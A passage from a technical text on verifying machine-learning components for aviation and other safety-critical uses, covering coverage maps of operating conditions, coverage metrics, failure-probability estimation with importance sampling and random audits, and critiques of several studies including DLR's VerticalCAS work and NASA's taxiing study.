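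Pushing a simulation harder toward uncertain states also makes it more likely to reach states that the real material would not. In *Benchmarking short-range machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations of metal/electrolyte interfaces* (2026), simulations with early models often became unstable because ions drifted too close to a metal surface. The researchers added configurations from shortly before the breakdown to the training data and discarded unlikely ones. A quantum calculation can show that the model's forces are wrong in such a state, but not whether the real material would reach it.

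In the robot experiments, a physics simulator produces the motion, so a wrong prediction of $V$ can't create an impossible pose. But if the network confidently predicts that a recoverable state is unrecoverable, the exploration policy avoids it, and no new data corrects the mistake. For the car, Feng and colleagues also found many recoverable states that lie beyond unrecoverable ones. They argue that these states matter little because the car could reach them only by passing through failure or after a severe disturbance. That argument is reasonable as long as the exploration policy's pushes are as varied as those in real use. A person who lifts a robot and sets it down badly could put it in a state that no hip adjustment or push on the torso would produce.

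A tester can look for such gaps using states reached in some other way. Feng and colleagues tested the monitor with pushes that were twice as strong as the exploration policy's and also struck the pelvis and feet. Its coverage fell from 0.94 on states from ordinary starts to 0.82 after these pushes. For atomic models, it helps to check particular behaviours as well as the average error. In a 2026 study of a battery electrolyte, which Chepkasov and colleagues also describe, two kinds of model still produced false pairing of lithium ions after their initial training seemed sufficient, and removing it took several more rounds.

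## Building a coverage map of the operating conditions

A search produces a list of tests, each with its conditions and result. A coverage map places those tests within the operational design domain (ODD), so an engineer can see where the component works, where it fails and where nobody has tested it.

To build a coverage map, a tester divides the operational design domain into cells, puts each test in the cell that contains its conditions, and labels every cell by a rule chosen beforehand. For a runway detector, a cell might span half a mile of distance and half a degree of glide slope. The rule might call a cell reliable if it holds at least 20 tests and no failures, unreliable if it holds two or more failures, and unknown otherwise. Under this rule, a cell with only five tests, all passed, would be unknown.

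Few cells get 20 tests, so a surrogate model often predicts the remaining labels. Level set estimation, for instance, can label a condition as working even if no test was run near it. The map should mark predicted labels differently from measured ones.

### Measures of coverage

A coverage measure reduces the map to one number. The simplest measure is the share of cells that contain at least one test. This share depends heavily on the number of cells, which is $b^d$ for $d$ parameters with $b$ bins each. Ten bins per parameter give 1,000 cells for three parameters and ten billion for ten. A thousand random tests would occupy about 63% of the cells with three parameters and at most 0.00001% with ten. Using two bins per parameter reduces the ten-parameter map to 1,024 cells, but each cell then spans half the range of every parameter.

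Combinatorial coverage keeps the numbers manageable by looking at only $t$ parameters at a time:

$$CC^t = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|},$$

where $U^t$ is the set of possible combinations of $t$ values and $D^t$ the set that occurs in the tests. Ten parameters with ten bins each have 4,500 possible pairs of values. One test contains 45 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 100 tests. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000.

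The argument for covering pairs of conditions but not larger combinations comes from ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with their size, while the number of extra faults they trigger drops rapidly beyond pairs. A trained network may not follow that pattern, since it might fail only when low sun, a steep approach and a wet runway occur together.

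In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and which of 25 regions it falls into when an autoencoder compresses it. They counted an image as uncovered if any two of its factor values never occurred together in the upright digits.

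At 45 degrees, about 83% of the images counted as covered. The network got 49% of these right, compared with 18% of the uncovered images. Coverage thus separated easier images from harder ones, but the network was still unreliable on the covered ones.

To compare whole datasets, Cody and colleagues use the share of combinations in one set, $A$, that are missing from another, $B$:

$$SDCC^t(A, B) = \frac{|A^t \setminus B^t|}{|A^t|}.$$

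The share of pairs in the rotated images that were new to the network changed little, from 7% at 15 degrees to 9% at 90 degrees, although accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. Cody and colleagues' evidence for a link between coverage and error across the angles rests on this second share, which measures what the test images lack rather than what is new in them.

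Coverage also differs from dataset size. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe two sets of satellite images for detecting aircraft. A model trained on the larger set of 21,151 images lost accuracy on the smaller set of 10,849, while a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. They report that set difference coverage could have predicted this.

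Other measures treat tests as points in space. Let $V$ be the volume of the ODD and $x_i$ the tested conditions. The average distance to the nearest test is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{V}\int \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert\, dx.$$

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the tests, and its volume divided by $V$ is another measure of coverage. The union-of-spheres measure is the share of the ODD that lies inside at least one ball of radius $r$ centered on a test.

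In an invented example, a parameter runs from 0 to 10. One set of six tests lies at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5, with a large gap between 2.5 and 7.5. Another set spreads six tests evenly across the range.

| Measure | Tests with a gap | Evenly spread tests |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied cells, out of ten | 60% | 60% |
| Average distance to nearest test | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Convex hull | 90% | 83% |
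| Spheres, radius 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Spheres, radius 1 | 70% | 100% |

The hull gives the set with the gap the better score, and a new test in the gap would not change that score. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) found the same fault in eight case studies, where the hull filled in holes and joined separate clusters. The average distance reflects the gap, but a small gap may barely change it. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) therefore combines the hull with two measures of the gaps inside it. It assigns each test the area closer to it than to any other test, then reports the largest such area and how much the areas vary.

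With spheres, the result depends on the radius. If a tester adds up the spheres without subtracting their overlaps, a radius of 1 gives the set with the gap a coverage of 120%. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (2022) sets each radius from the data. It draws a sphere around each reference sample out to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then calculates the share of spheres that contain at least one new sample.

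Kernel density estimation replaces each ball with a smooth bump $K$ of width $h$. For one parameter and $n$ tests, the density is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right),$$

and regions of low density are poorly covered. With bell-shaped bumps of width 1, the density in the middle of the gap is about a twenty-fourth of its value at 1.5. With a width of 3, the two densities are almost equal (0.068 and 0.069), and the gap has vanished from the map. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, report that Hirschle and colleagues compared hulls and spheres in 2024 and proposed kernel density as an alternative that scales better.

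Every one of these percentages also needs a known ODD as its denominator. Experts usually write the ODD as a list of ranges, which says little about how the parameters depend on each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build it from recorded conditions instead. Each record has an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Together they give

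$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

Two records with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point give $\alpha = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The point belongs to the ODD if $\alpha$ reaches a threshold, which Christensen and colleagues set by choosing what share of genuine conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the bump that contributes most and checks again. The resulting domain can have holes and curved edges. But a team that measured coverage with the same records would get a high score because those records defined the domain, so it needs separate tests.

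### The German Aerospace Center's method

For their own method, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) went back to counting cells, because the European aviation regulator, EASA, expects test data to cover the whole ODD. Most of the method consists of reducing the number of cells before anyone counts them:

1. Group related parameters. The type and intensity of precipitation, for example, can become a single "precipitation condition", if a check shows that the merger hides no difference that matters for safety.
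2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or needs estimating from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not safety-critical. Removing combinations that are merely unlikely requires the regulator's consent.
4. Divide what remains into bins, with smaller bins where a parameter matters more for safety.
5. Count a cell as covered if at least one data point from an executed scenario lies in it.
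6. List the empty cells, turn them into new scenarios, run these and return to step 5. Coverage is sufficient only when it reaches 100%.

The case study is VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has too few parameters to need grouping. The table lists the bins before and after Stefani and colleagues reduced two of the parameters to a single bin.

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins after reduction |
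|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Two rules then removed more cells. The first uses the greatest height difference from which the aircraft could still come within 100 feet of each other in the remaining time $\tau$, in seconds. The other aircraft flies level in these scenarios, so only the own aircraft closes the gap, at up to 3,200 feet per minute:

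$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\ 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right).$$

With ten seconds left, the rule removes every cell with a difference larger than 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, it removes nothing. The second rule removes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

Together the rules reduced 192,000 cells to 76,416. Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. Despite their number, these rows occupied only 6,455 of the original cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the remaining ones (2.62%). Coverage fell because the rules had removed 69% of the occupied cells, compared with 60.2% of all cells. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, and the useful output is the list of 74,415 empty cells.

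Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. The first rule supports this, but the second casts doubt on it. Suppose the aircraft is 200 feet below the other one and descending, with 20 seconds left. The first rule keeps this cell, because the aircraft could still climb more than 1,000 feet. The second removes it, because the two are moving apart. A wrong advisory to climb, which is the kind of error the tests should find, could turn this into a collision course.

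Using a single bin for each of two parameters gave the largest reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000. Stefani and colleagues argue that one of these, the previous advisory, keeps the advice consistent over time and does not describe the encounter's geometry. But the previous advisory is an input to the system, and testing only one value leaves the other eight untested. Even full coverage of the reduced space would also omit every encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

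The list of gaps can guide a search, but it doesn't rank the empty cells. A surrogate could rank them by predicted failure or by uncertainty, and Stefani and colleagues suggest prioritizing likely conditions.

### Whether the tests match the expected conditions

A map can be full even when its tests are in the wrong proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026) added a check of representativeness, meaning whether each parameter's values follow the distribution expected in use. This target distribution serves as the operational profile, one parameter at a time. It should come from real flights if possible, and otherwise from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order.

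A common way to compare data with a target is the chi-squared statistic,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_j \frac{(O_j - n p_j)^2}{n p_j},$$

where $O_j$ is the number of data points in bin $j$, $p_j$ the share expected there and $n$ the total. It fails on large datasets. Suppose the target puts half the data in each of two bins and the actual split is 51 to 49. With 100 points, $\chi^2$ is 0.04, which is no cause for concern. With a million points it is 400, far above the usual limit of 3.84, though the split is the same. On the simulation data, the test rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly.

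Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with two measures that don't grow with the size of the dataset. One is Cramér's V, which they define as $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$ and which is 0.02 in both versions of the example. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j},$$

where $P_j$ is the expected share and $Q_j$ the actual one. It reacts strongly to bins in which the target expects data and there is almost none.

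The relative altitudes in the VerticalCAS data occupied about 90% of their bins over a range of ±2,800 feet. But their divergence from the assumed target distribution was 1.04, well above the proposed failure level of 0.5, because most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero and the target was much broader. Stefani and colleagues concede that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences, so part of the divergence may come from a target that is too broad.

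Cramér's V for the same altitudes was 0.17, which they rate as "good". That value is hard to reconcile with their formula, which would give at least 0.8 if 80% of the data lay within 500 feet of zero and the target put 40% there. Their discussion also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom, which with 100 bins would shrink V about tenfold and could explain the rating. The thresholds come from a scale without that division, so a team that applied them to the divided value could accept badly skewed data.

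Under their final rule, a parameter passes only if every bin contains data and both measures are within limits, so the altitudes fail the first condition. Because the rule treats each parameter separately, data can match the target for altitude and for vertical rate but include no steep descents at low altitude. This is why a check of parameter combinations follows.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes an earlier study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, completed in April 2023, of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for planning maintenance on the ground. The study proposed a simpler way to check coverage, by dividing the ODD into subspaces and confirming that each contains enough examples. Stefani and colleagues object that the study demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye and did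 not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

ForMuLA also compared the durations of flight phases with their target distributions, mainly using a chi-squared test. Its problem was the opposite of DLR's: the dataset was small, so the bins held too few data points for a reliable test. According to its report, the test could reject data that visually matched the target. DLR's version is more demanding and easier to repeat, but it accepts a single data point per cell, whereas ForMuLA called for enough examples in each subspace.

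An adaptive search chooses tests that are deliberately unrepresentative of actual use, so neither check of proportions suits its record. One test per cell is also unrepresentative, unless all cells are equally common in use. A team that wants its tests both to cover every cell and to represent actual use needs a separate sample drawn from the operational profile, or must weight its results afterwards.

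### A map made by active search: NASA's taxiing study

NASA's SYSAI tool builds its map while it searches. He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, used it on a system that steers an aircraft down a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller then corrects the steering. SYSAI ran the whole system in the simulator X-Plane, so a failure meant that the aircraft strayed too far, not just that one estimate was wrong. According to He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, each run took about three minutes, so 300 runs would take 15 hours.

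The surrogate consists of regression trees. Each tree divides the space of conditions into boxes and fits a simple model in each box. A new result changes only the part of the tree around it, so updating takes little computation. SYSAI keeps many trees and estimates the surrogate's uncertainty from how much they differ. Unlike DLR's fixed grid, the trees can use small boxes where the behaviour changes and large ones elsewhere.

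An acquisition function called boundary-EI concentrates the tests near the failure boundary. It loosely follows a score that Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis proposed in 2008. In that score, a test with result $y$ earns

$$\epsilon^2 - (y - h)^2$$

if $y$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the threshold $h$, and nothing otherwise, where $\epsilon$ is proportional to the surrogate uncertainty. The score is the average of this reward over the results that the surrogate predicts. With a threshold of 40 feet from the centre line and an $\epsilon$ of 10 feet, a result of 43 feet earns 91 and a result of 55 feet earns nothing. The highest scores go to conditions whose predicted result is both close to the threshold and uncertain.

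Finally, SYSAI describes the regions with shapes such as rectangles, triangles and ellipsoids. In one map, the safe starting positions and headings form a region that an ellipse can approximate. Engineers can read such a shape, and software on board can check whether the aircraft is inside it. The shape should lie inside the true safe region, because any part outside it would label failing conditions as safe.

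The most striking result was that the network's success rate depended on the time of day, even in clear weather on the same runway. The network had trained only on images from 9 a.m. Its success rate was lower earlier in the morning, when images are darker, and high from 9 a.m. to about 1 p.m. After that, the wing cast a shadow on the runway, which made the success rate fall so sharply that the system was useless.

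The two accounts differ on when the drop begins. He and colleagues put it after 1 p.m., while He and Schumann put it after 2 p.m. and propose a rule that allows operation from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. Either way, the permitted hours include at least half an hour of poor performance. A team that turns a map into an operating limit should instead set the limit some margin inside the safe region.

SYSAI also mapped the effect of dirt on the lens by placing a black square at different positions in the image. In most positions the square had little effect, but near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel it greatly increased the distance from the centre line. He and Schumann made the same map for a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. They propose switching to the second network when dirt appears in a position where the first performs badly.

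Some failures on such a map have causes other than the network. In the experiment with brightness and contrast, the aircraft veered left off the runway in most failed runs, but in one it never moved because its engine had run out of fuel. Someone has to check the individual failures before trusting the regions drawn around them. Neither account compares the search with random testing, so the study gives stronger evidence that such maps are useful than that the search chooses tests efficiently.

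### Omitted parameters and variation inside a cell

If the ODD of the taxiing system had listed only starting position, heading and contrast, testers who left the simulator's clock at 9 a.m. could have covered every cell and found a large, well-defined safe region. The aircraft would still have left the runway in the afternoon, and the map would not have shown this failure.

Cody and colleagues saw a version of this with their digits. The link between coverage and error disappeared when they left out the region from the autoencoder, the only one of the four factors that depended on rotation. The images and the network's errors had not changed, but the remaining factors could not distinguish upright digits from rotated ones.

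An omitted parameter is hardest to notice when the simulator holds it at a default value, because repeated tests of the same cell then give consistent results. Varying such settings at random can reveal the omission. If the taxiing system succeeded in 90% of morning runs and 10% of afternoon runs, and testers split their runs evenly between the two, the success rate in every cell would settle near 50%. That pattern would tip testers off to look for another parameter. This only works for settings that the simulator has. X-Plane draws shadows, so it could reveal the shadow problem, but a simulator without shadows would not have reproduced the afternoon failures.

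Results can also vary inside a cell because the listed parameters themselves vary there. The VerticalCAS cells are fairly small, at 30 feet by 200 feet per minute by one second, but testers need coarser bins for ODDs with more parameters. Adding parameters also makes failures inside a cell harder to find. A failure region that spans half of a cell's width in every parameter fills 12.5% of the cell with three parameters, but only 0.1% with ten, so a single random test in the ten-parameter cell would miss it 99.9% of the time. For a learned component, a pass at one point is therefore weak evidence about the rest of its cell.

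One response is to divide a cell further whenever its tests disagree, much as regression trees do, but this helps only after a test has found the odd result. Another is to prove mathematically that a property holds at every point in the cell. ForMuLA applied such formal methods to the bearing network, checking properties that included stability, robustness and monotonicity (Cofer, 2023). A stability proof, for instance, can show that small changes in the input never change the output by more than a set amount. EASA notes that the tools need further development before they scale to larger models. Networks that take camera images, such as runway detectors and taxiing systems, have far more inputs than one that estimates bearing life, so testers mostly have to rely on more tests per cell for them.

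## From a map to a failure probability

A coverage map gives a separate result for each region. To compare a component with a safety target, such as at most one failure in 1,000 uses, an engineer has to combine these results into one number. If region $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of all use and the component fails there with probability $\lambda_i$, the overall failure probability is

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i.$$

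The shares come from the operational profile and the regional failure probabilities from tests.

### Adding up the regions

If a tester draws $n$ tests at random from a region with true failure rate $p$, the chance that they all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If they all do, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about $3/n$. The example below has two regions and no failures.

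| Region | Share of use | Tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rare | 10% | 30 | 10% | 1.00% |

The combined bound is about 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the rare region. Another 3,000 passing tests in the common region would barely change it, while another 270 in the rare region would lower it to 0.19%. If all tests pass, the combined bound is lowest when the number of tests in each region is proportional to the square root of that region's share, which here means three tests in the common region for every one in the rare region. Dividing the same 3,030 tests that way would give a bound of 0.16%.

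Each regional bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. For 95% joint confidence, the tester can use 97.5% bounds, which are about $3.7/n$. The combined bound then rises to 1.3%.

Adding bounds becomes very pessimistic with many regions, because it assumes that every region fails as often as its tests allow. A single pass gives an upper bound of 95%, so a map with one pass in every cell, the minimum that Stefani and colleagues set for the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS, would have a combined bound of 95%, however many cells it had. The bound would be much lower if all cells were equally common in use and the tester picked a random condition within each. The $3/n$ rule would then apply to the total number of tests, and passes in all 76,416 cells would give a bound of 0.004%, but real encounters are not spread so evenly.

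### Correcting for a targeted search

These bounds require random tests, but an active search favours some conditions by design. That is why 57% of the runway detector's tests failed, compared with an estimated failure rate of 0.58% in use.

Importance sampling corrects for uneven sampling, provided the tester knows how likely the procedure was to pick each condition. If conditions occur in use with density $p(x)$ and the tester draws $N$ of them from a different density $q(x)$, the estimate is

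$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose low sun makes up 1% of landings and a tester draws half of 1,000 tests from it. Each low-sun test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 300 of those 500 tests fail and all the others pass, the estimate is 300 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.6%. Ordinary random testing would have produced about six failures instead of 300, and a much less precise estimate.

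A bad $q$ can give a less precise estimate than plain random testing. If a failure region makes up 1% of use but $q$ gives it only 0.1% of the tests, each failure there has a weight of 10, and 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing the region altogether. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) shows that one test would give the exact answer with the ideal $q$, which draws only failing conditions, in proportion to how common they are. Building this $q$ requires already knowing the failure probability.

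A "defensive mixture" limits this problem by keeping some of the tests random. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share $\alpha$ of their tests from the region where a surrogate predicts failure and the rest from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure probability is at most

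$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\bar Z$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the weighted results.

One of their two examples was a car that has to brake behind another. They took the starting conditions that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated it braking at only 3 m/s². It crashed from about 0.85% of those conditions. As the number of tests grew, the bound from importance sampling approached the true rate considerably faster than the bound from random testing. The other example was a quadrotor that has to stay within a range of heights. After a million simulated flights with each method, the bounds were 1.38% for importance sampling and 1.43% for random testing, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The surrogate's failure region missed some failures, and only 15% of the tests came from that region.

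The formula is less useful for small test budgets. With 1,000 tests, half of them targeted, and no failures, it gives a 95% upper bound of 1.7% on the failure probability, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 random tests with no failures.

The tests that built the surrogate don't count towards Dietrich and colleagues' bound, which needs independent draws from a fixed $q$. To avoid wasting tests, Renganathan and Booth update $q$ as results come in and weight every result by the average of all versions of $q$ used so far. They also mix in some draws from the operational profile, because an earlier method without them could miss isolated failure regions. They prove that their search reaches every region, but only as the number of tests grows without limit.

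### Auditing the map

Importance sampling corrects for where the tests were, but it can't correct a wrong prediction about a test that nobody ran. For components that always give the same result for the same input, Moss and colleagues compute the failure probability from the surrogate alone:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure at grid point $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The runway detector's 0.58% thus rests on 250,000 predictions from 999 real tests. A finer grid would repeat the surrogate's mistakes in more detail. If the surrogate wrongly predicts success in a region that makes up 0.5% of use, the true failure probability is 1.08%, nearly twice the estimate. For components with random results, Moss and colleagues weight the real outcomes instead. This removes the dependence on predicted results, although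 a failure region that no test has reached still adds nothing to the estimate.

The map therefore needs a separate random audit. Once the labels are final, the tester draws new conditions from the operational profile, restricted to the part of the map labelled as working, and runs the real component on them. Suppose the map labels 0.58% of use as failing and all 300 audit tests in the rest pass. Even if the component always fails in the 0.58%, its overall failure probability is at most about 1.6% with 95% confidence. Without a map, 300 random tests would probably include about two failures, which would give a bound of 2.1%. The map helps because the audit runs no tests on conditions already counted as failures.

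The table shows how likely an audit is to find a failure region that the map missed, assuming the component always fails there.

| Region's share of use | 300 audit tests | 3,000 audit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

A few hundred tests are thus enough to catch a seriously wrong map but not a small region of failures. If engineers retrain the component after a failed audit, they need a new audit, because retraining can introduce failures elsewhere.

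An audit in a simulator is also subject to the simulator's errors. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article about Dietrich and colleagues' method, states that their bound is valid only if the simulator is close enough to the real system and the operating distribution is appropriate.

### A reliability model made of small cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the weighted sum to classifiers. They estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives in operation, in four steps:

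1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different correct labels, and divide the input space into cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have a single correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation, from data that are assumed to follow the operational profile.
3. Run the classifier on random points in each cell and record the share it gets wrong. This measures local robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input produce errors.
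4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, add up the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

The third step requires each cell's correct label. If a cell contains labelled data, the method takes the label from the data, but if those labels conflict, it conservatively counts the whole cell as failing. For an empty cell, it uses the classifier's own majority answer, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score there.

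This rule may explain an odd pattern in Dong and colleagues' results on three artificial datasets with two input parameters.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test data follow the operational profile, the test error directly estimates the failure probability, so the method's estimate should roughly agree with it. The method's estimate is almost ten times lower than the test error when data are sparse, but only 1.5 times lower when they are dense, as one would expect if the method overlooked errors in empty cells. Dong and colleagues instead take low estimates like these as a sign that the classifiers are robust.

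The upper bounds also look too tight. For the main example, the 97.5% bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. With the reported variance, the paper's own formula gives a bound near 0.9%, so either the "variances" are standard deviations or the bounds are wrong.

For images, the number of cells is far too large. Dong and colleagues compress the images with an autoencoder, estimate the operational profile in the compressed space, and test small neighbourhoods around a random selection of images. Their main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines and must recognise six kinds of object, including oil barrels and its own docking cage. They compressed each image to eight numbers and found that a detector trained on deliberately disturbed images had a lower estimated failure probability than a normally trained one.

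The same kind of training reduced the average precision of a traffic-sign detector on a real wheeled robot from 0.98 to about 0.81. The reliability estimates suggested that this training could make the detector less reliable overall, which a test of robustness alone might not have shown.

The neighbourhoods all surround existing images, so the method tests only small disturbances of familiar scenes. If none of the images shows murky water, the estimate doesn't account for it. Dong and colleagues also assume that all disturbances within a neighbourhood are equally likely, though they acknowledge that natural changes, such as changes in lighting, may be distributed differently.

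### Estimates for each situation

Like an average test score, a single failure probability can hide weak regions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each component in each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the expected success rate and the uncertainty are

$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

A situation without data starts at a success rate of 50% and an uncertainty of 1. Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 uses of a component across eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on those rates. They then applied CUBICS to an object detector for driving scenes. The table shows the share of people the detector found.

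| Situation | People | Detected | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

Weighting each situation's failure rate by how often the situation occurred in the data gives the same overall rate as pooling, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how common each situation is, both of which pooling leaves out.

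Herd and colleagues class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation that needs more testing, but the data already point to a real weakness. If the detector's true detection rate in those conditions were 65% and detections were independent, it would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 times. The detections may not be independent, because the 22 people may come from only a few pictures and the detector may miss everyone in a picture for the same reason.

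CUBICS can also handle doubt about the situation. If a sensor reading suggests an 80% chance of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Wrong labels are more harmful. If 1% of the clear-day people, about 42, were mislabeled as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected rate for that situation would double to about 50%. By the formula above, the uncertainty would also drop from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be less accurate but appear more certain. Herd and colleagues conclude instead that such mistakes mostly blur the differences between situations and don't create false confidence.

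They acknowledge several other limits. As in any grid, adding parameters would leave most situations with little data. A missed pedestrian close to the car counts the same as one far away and half hidden. Old results count as much as new ones, and situations that nobody defined don't appear.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, make a still more local estimate by predicting a network's error on each individual image. The network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. They fitted a Gaussian process to its errors on 600 images, using the network's internal features as inputs. For a new image, the Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation for the error, from which an engineer can compute the probability that the error stays within a limit. For example, if the predicted error is 0.5 metres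 with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the true error has a 93% chance of being less than 2 metres in either direction.

On new images from the conditions used to fit the Gaussian process (clear and overcast weather at noon), 68% of the errors fell within one standard deviation and 91% within two. Asaadi and colleagues call this reasonably accurate, but 9% of errors fell outside two standard deviations instead of the expected 5%, and large errors are the ones that matter for safety. In fog, and in clear weather at 6 p.m., the predicted uncertainty was noticeably higher, and they conclude that neither the network nor the Gaussian process can be trusted in those conditions. The higher uncertainty is a useful warning, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Asaadi and colleagues also leave open how errors on single images combine into the probability that the aircraft strays too far.

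### Coverage is not correctness

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. *Predicting where faults can hide from testing* (Voas, Morell and Miller, 1991) explains why a test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault. A test reveals the fault only if it executes the line, the fault corrupts the program's data, and the corruption reaches the output. If half of all tests execute the line, 10% of those executions corrupt the data, and 20% of the corruptions reach the output, then 1% of tests fail. A hundred random tests would execute the line about 50 times and still have a 37% chance of missing the fault.

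In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller estimate all three probabilities by experiment. They count how often each line runs, change the line to see whether the data change, and overwrite a value in the data to see whether the output changes. They found that faults tend to stay hidden where many possible inputs lead to few possible outputs, as when a program keeps only the remainder of a division.

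Testing a cell of a coverage map has the same weakness as running a line of code, though the comparison is loose because a trained network has no faulty line to find. A test may trigger an internal error and still pass, because the error may not change the output this time. A pass-or-fail grade leaves out even more information. Voas and Miller recommend that programs return more of their internal data for this reason. Someone testing a runway detector can similarly record how well each predicted box overlaps the true one, to distinguish a cell full of near misses from a cell full of accurate detections.

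Voas and Miller also argue that passing tests are stronger evidence of correctness when a program is unlikely to contain faults that rarely cause failures. If any fault would make at least 1% of runs fail, passing 300 random tests gives about 95% confidence that the program has no faults. Nobody has such a minimum for a trained network, whose failure regions can be extremely small, so 300 passes show only that the network's failure rate is probably below 1%.

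### When to stop testing

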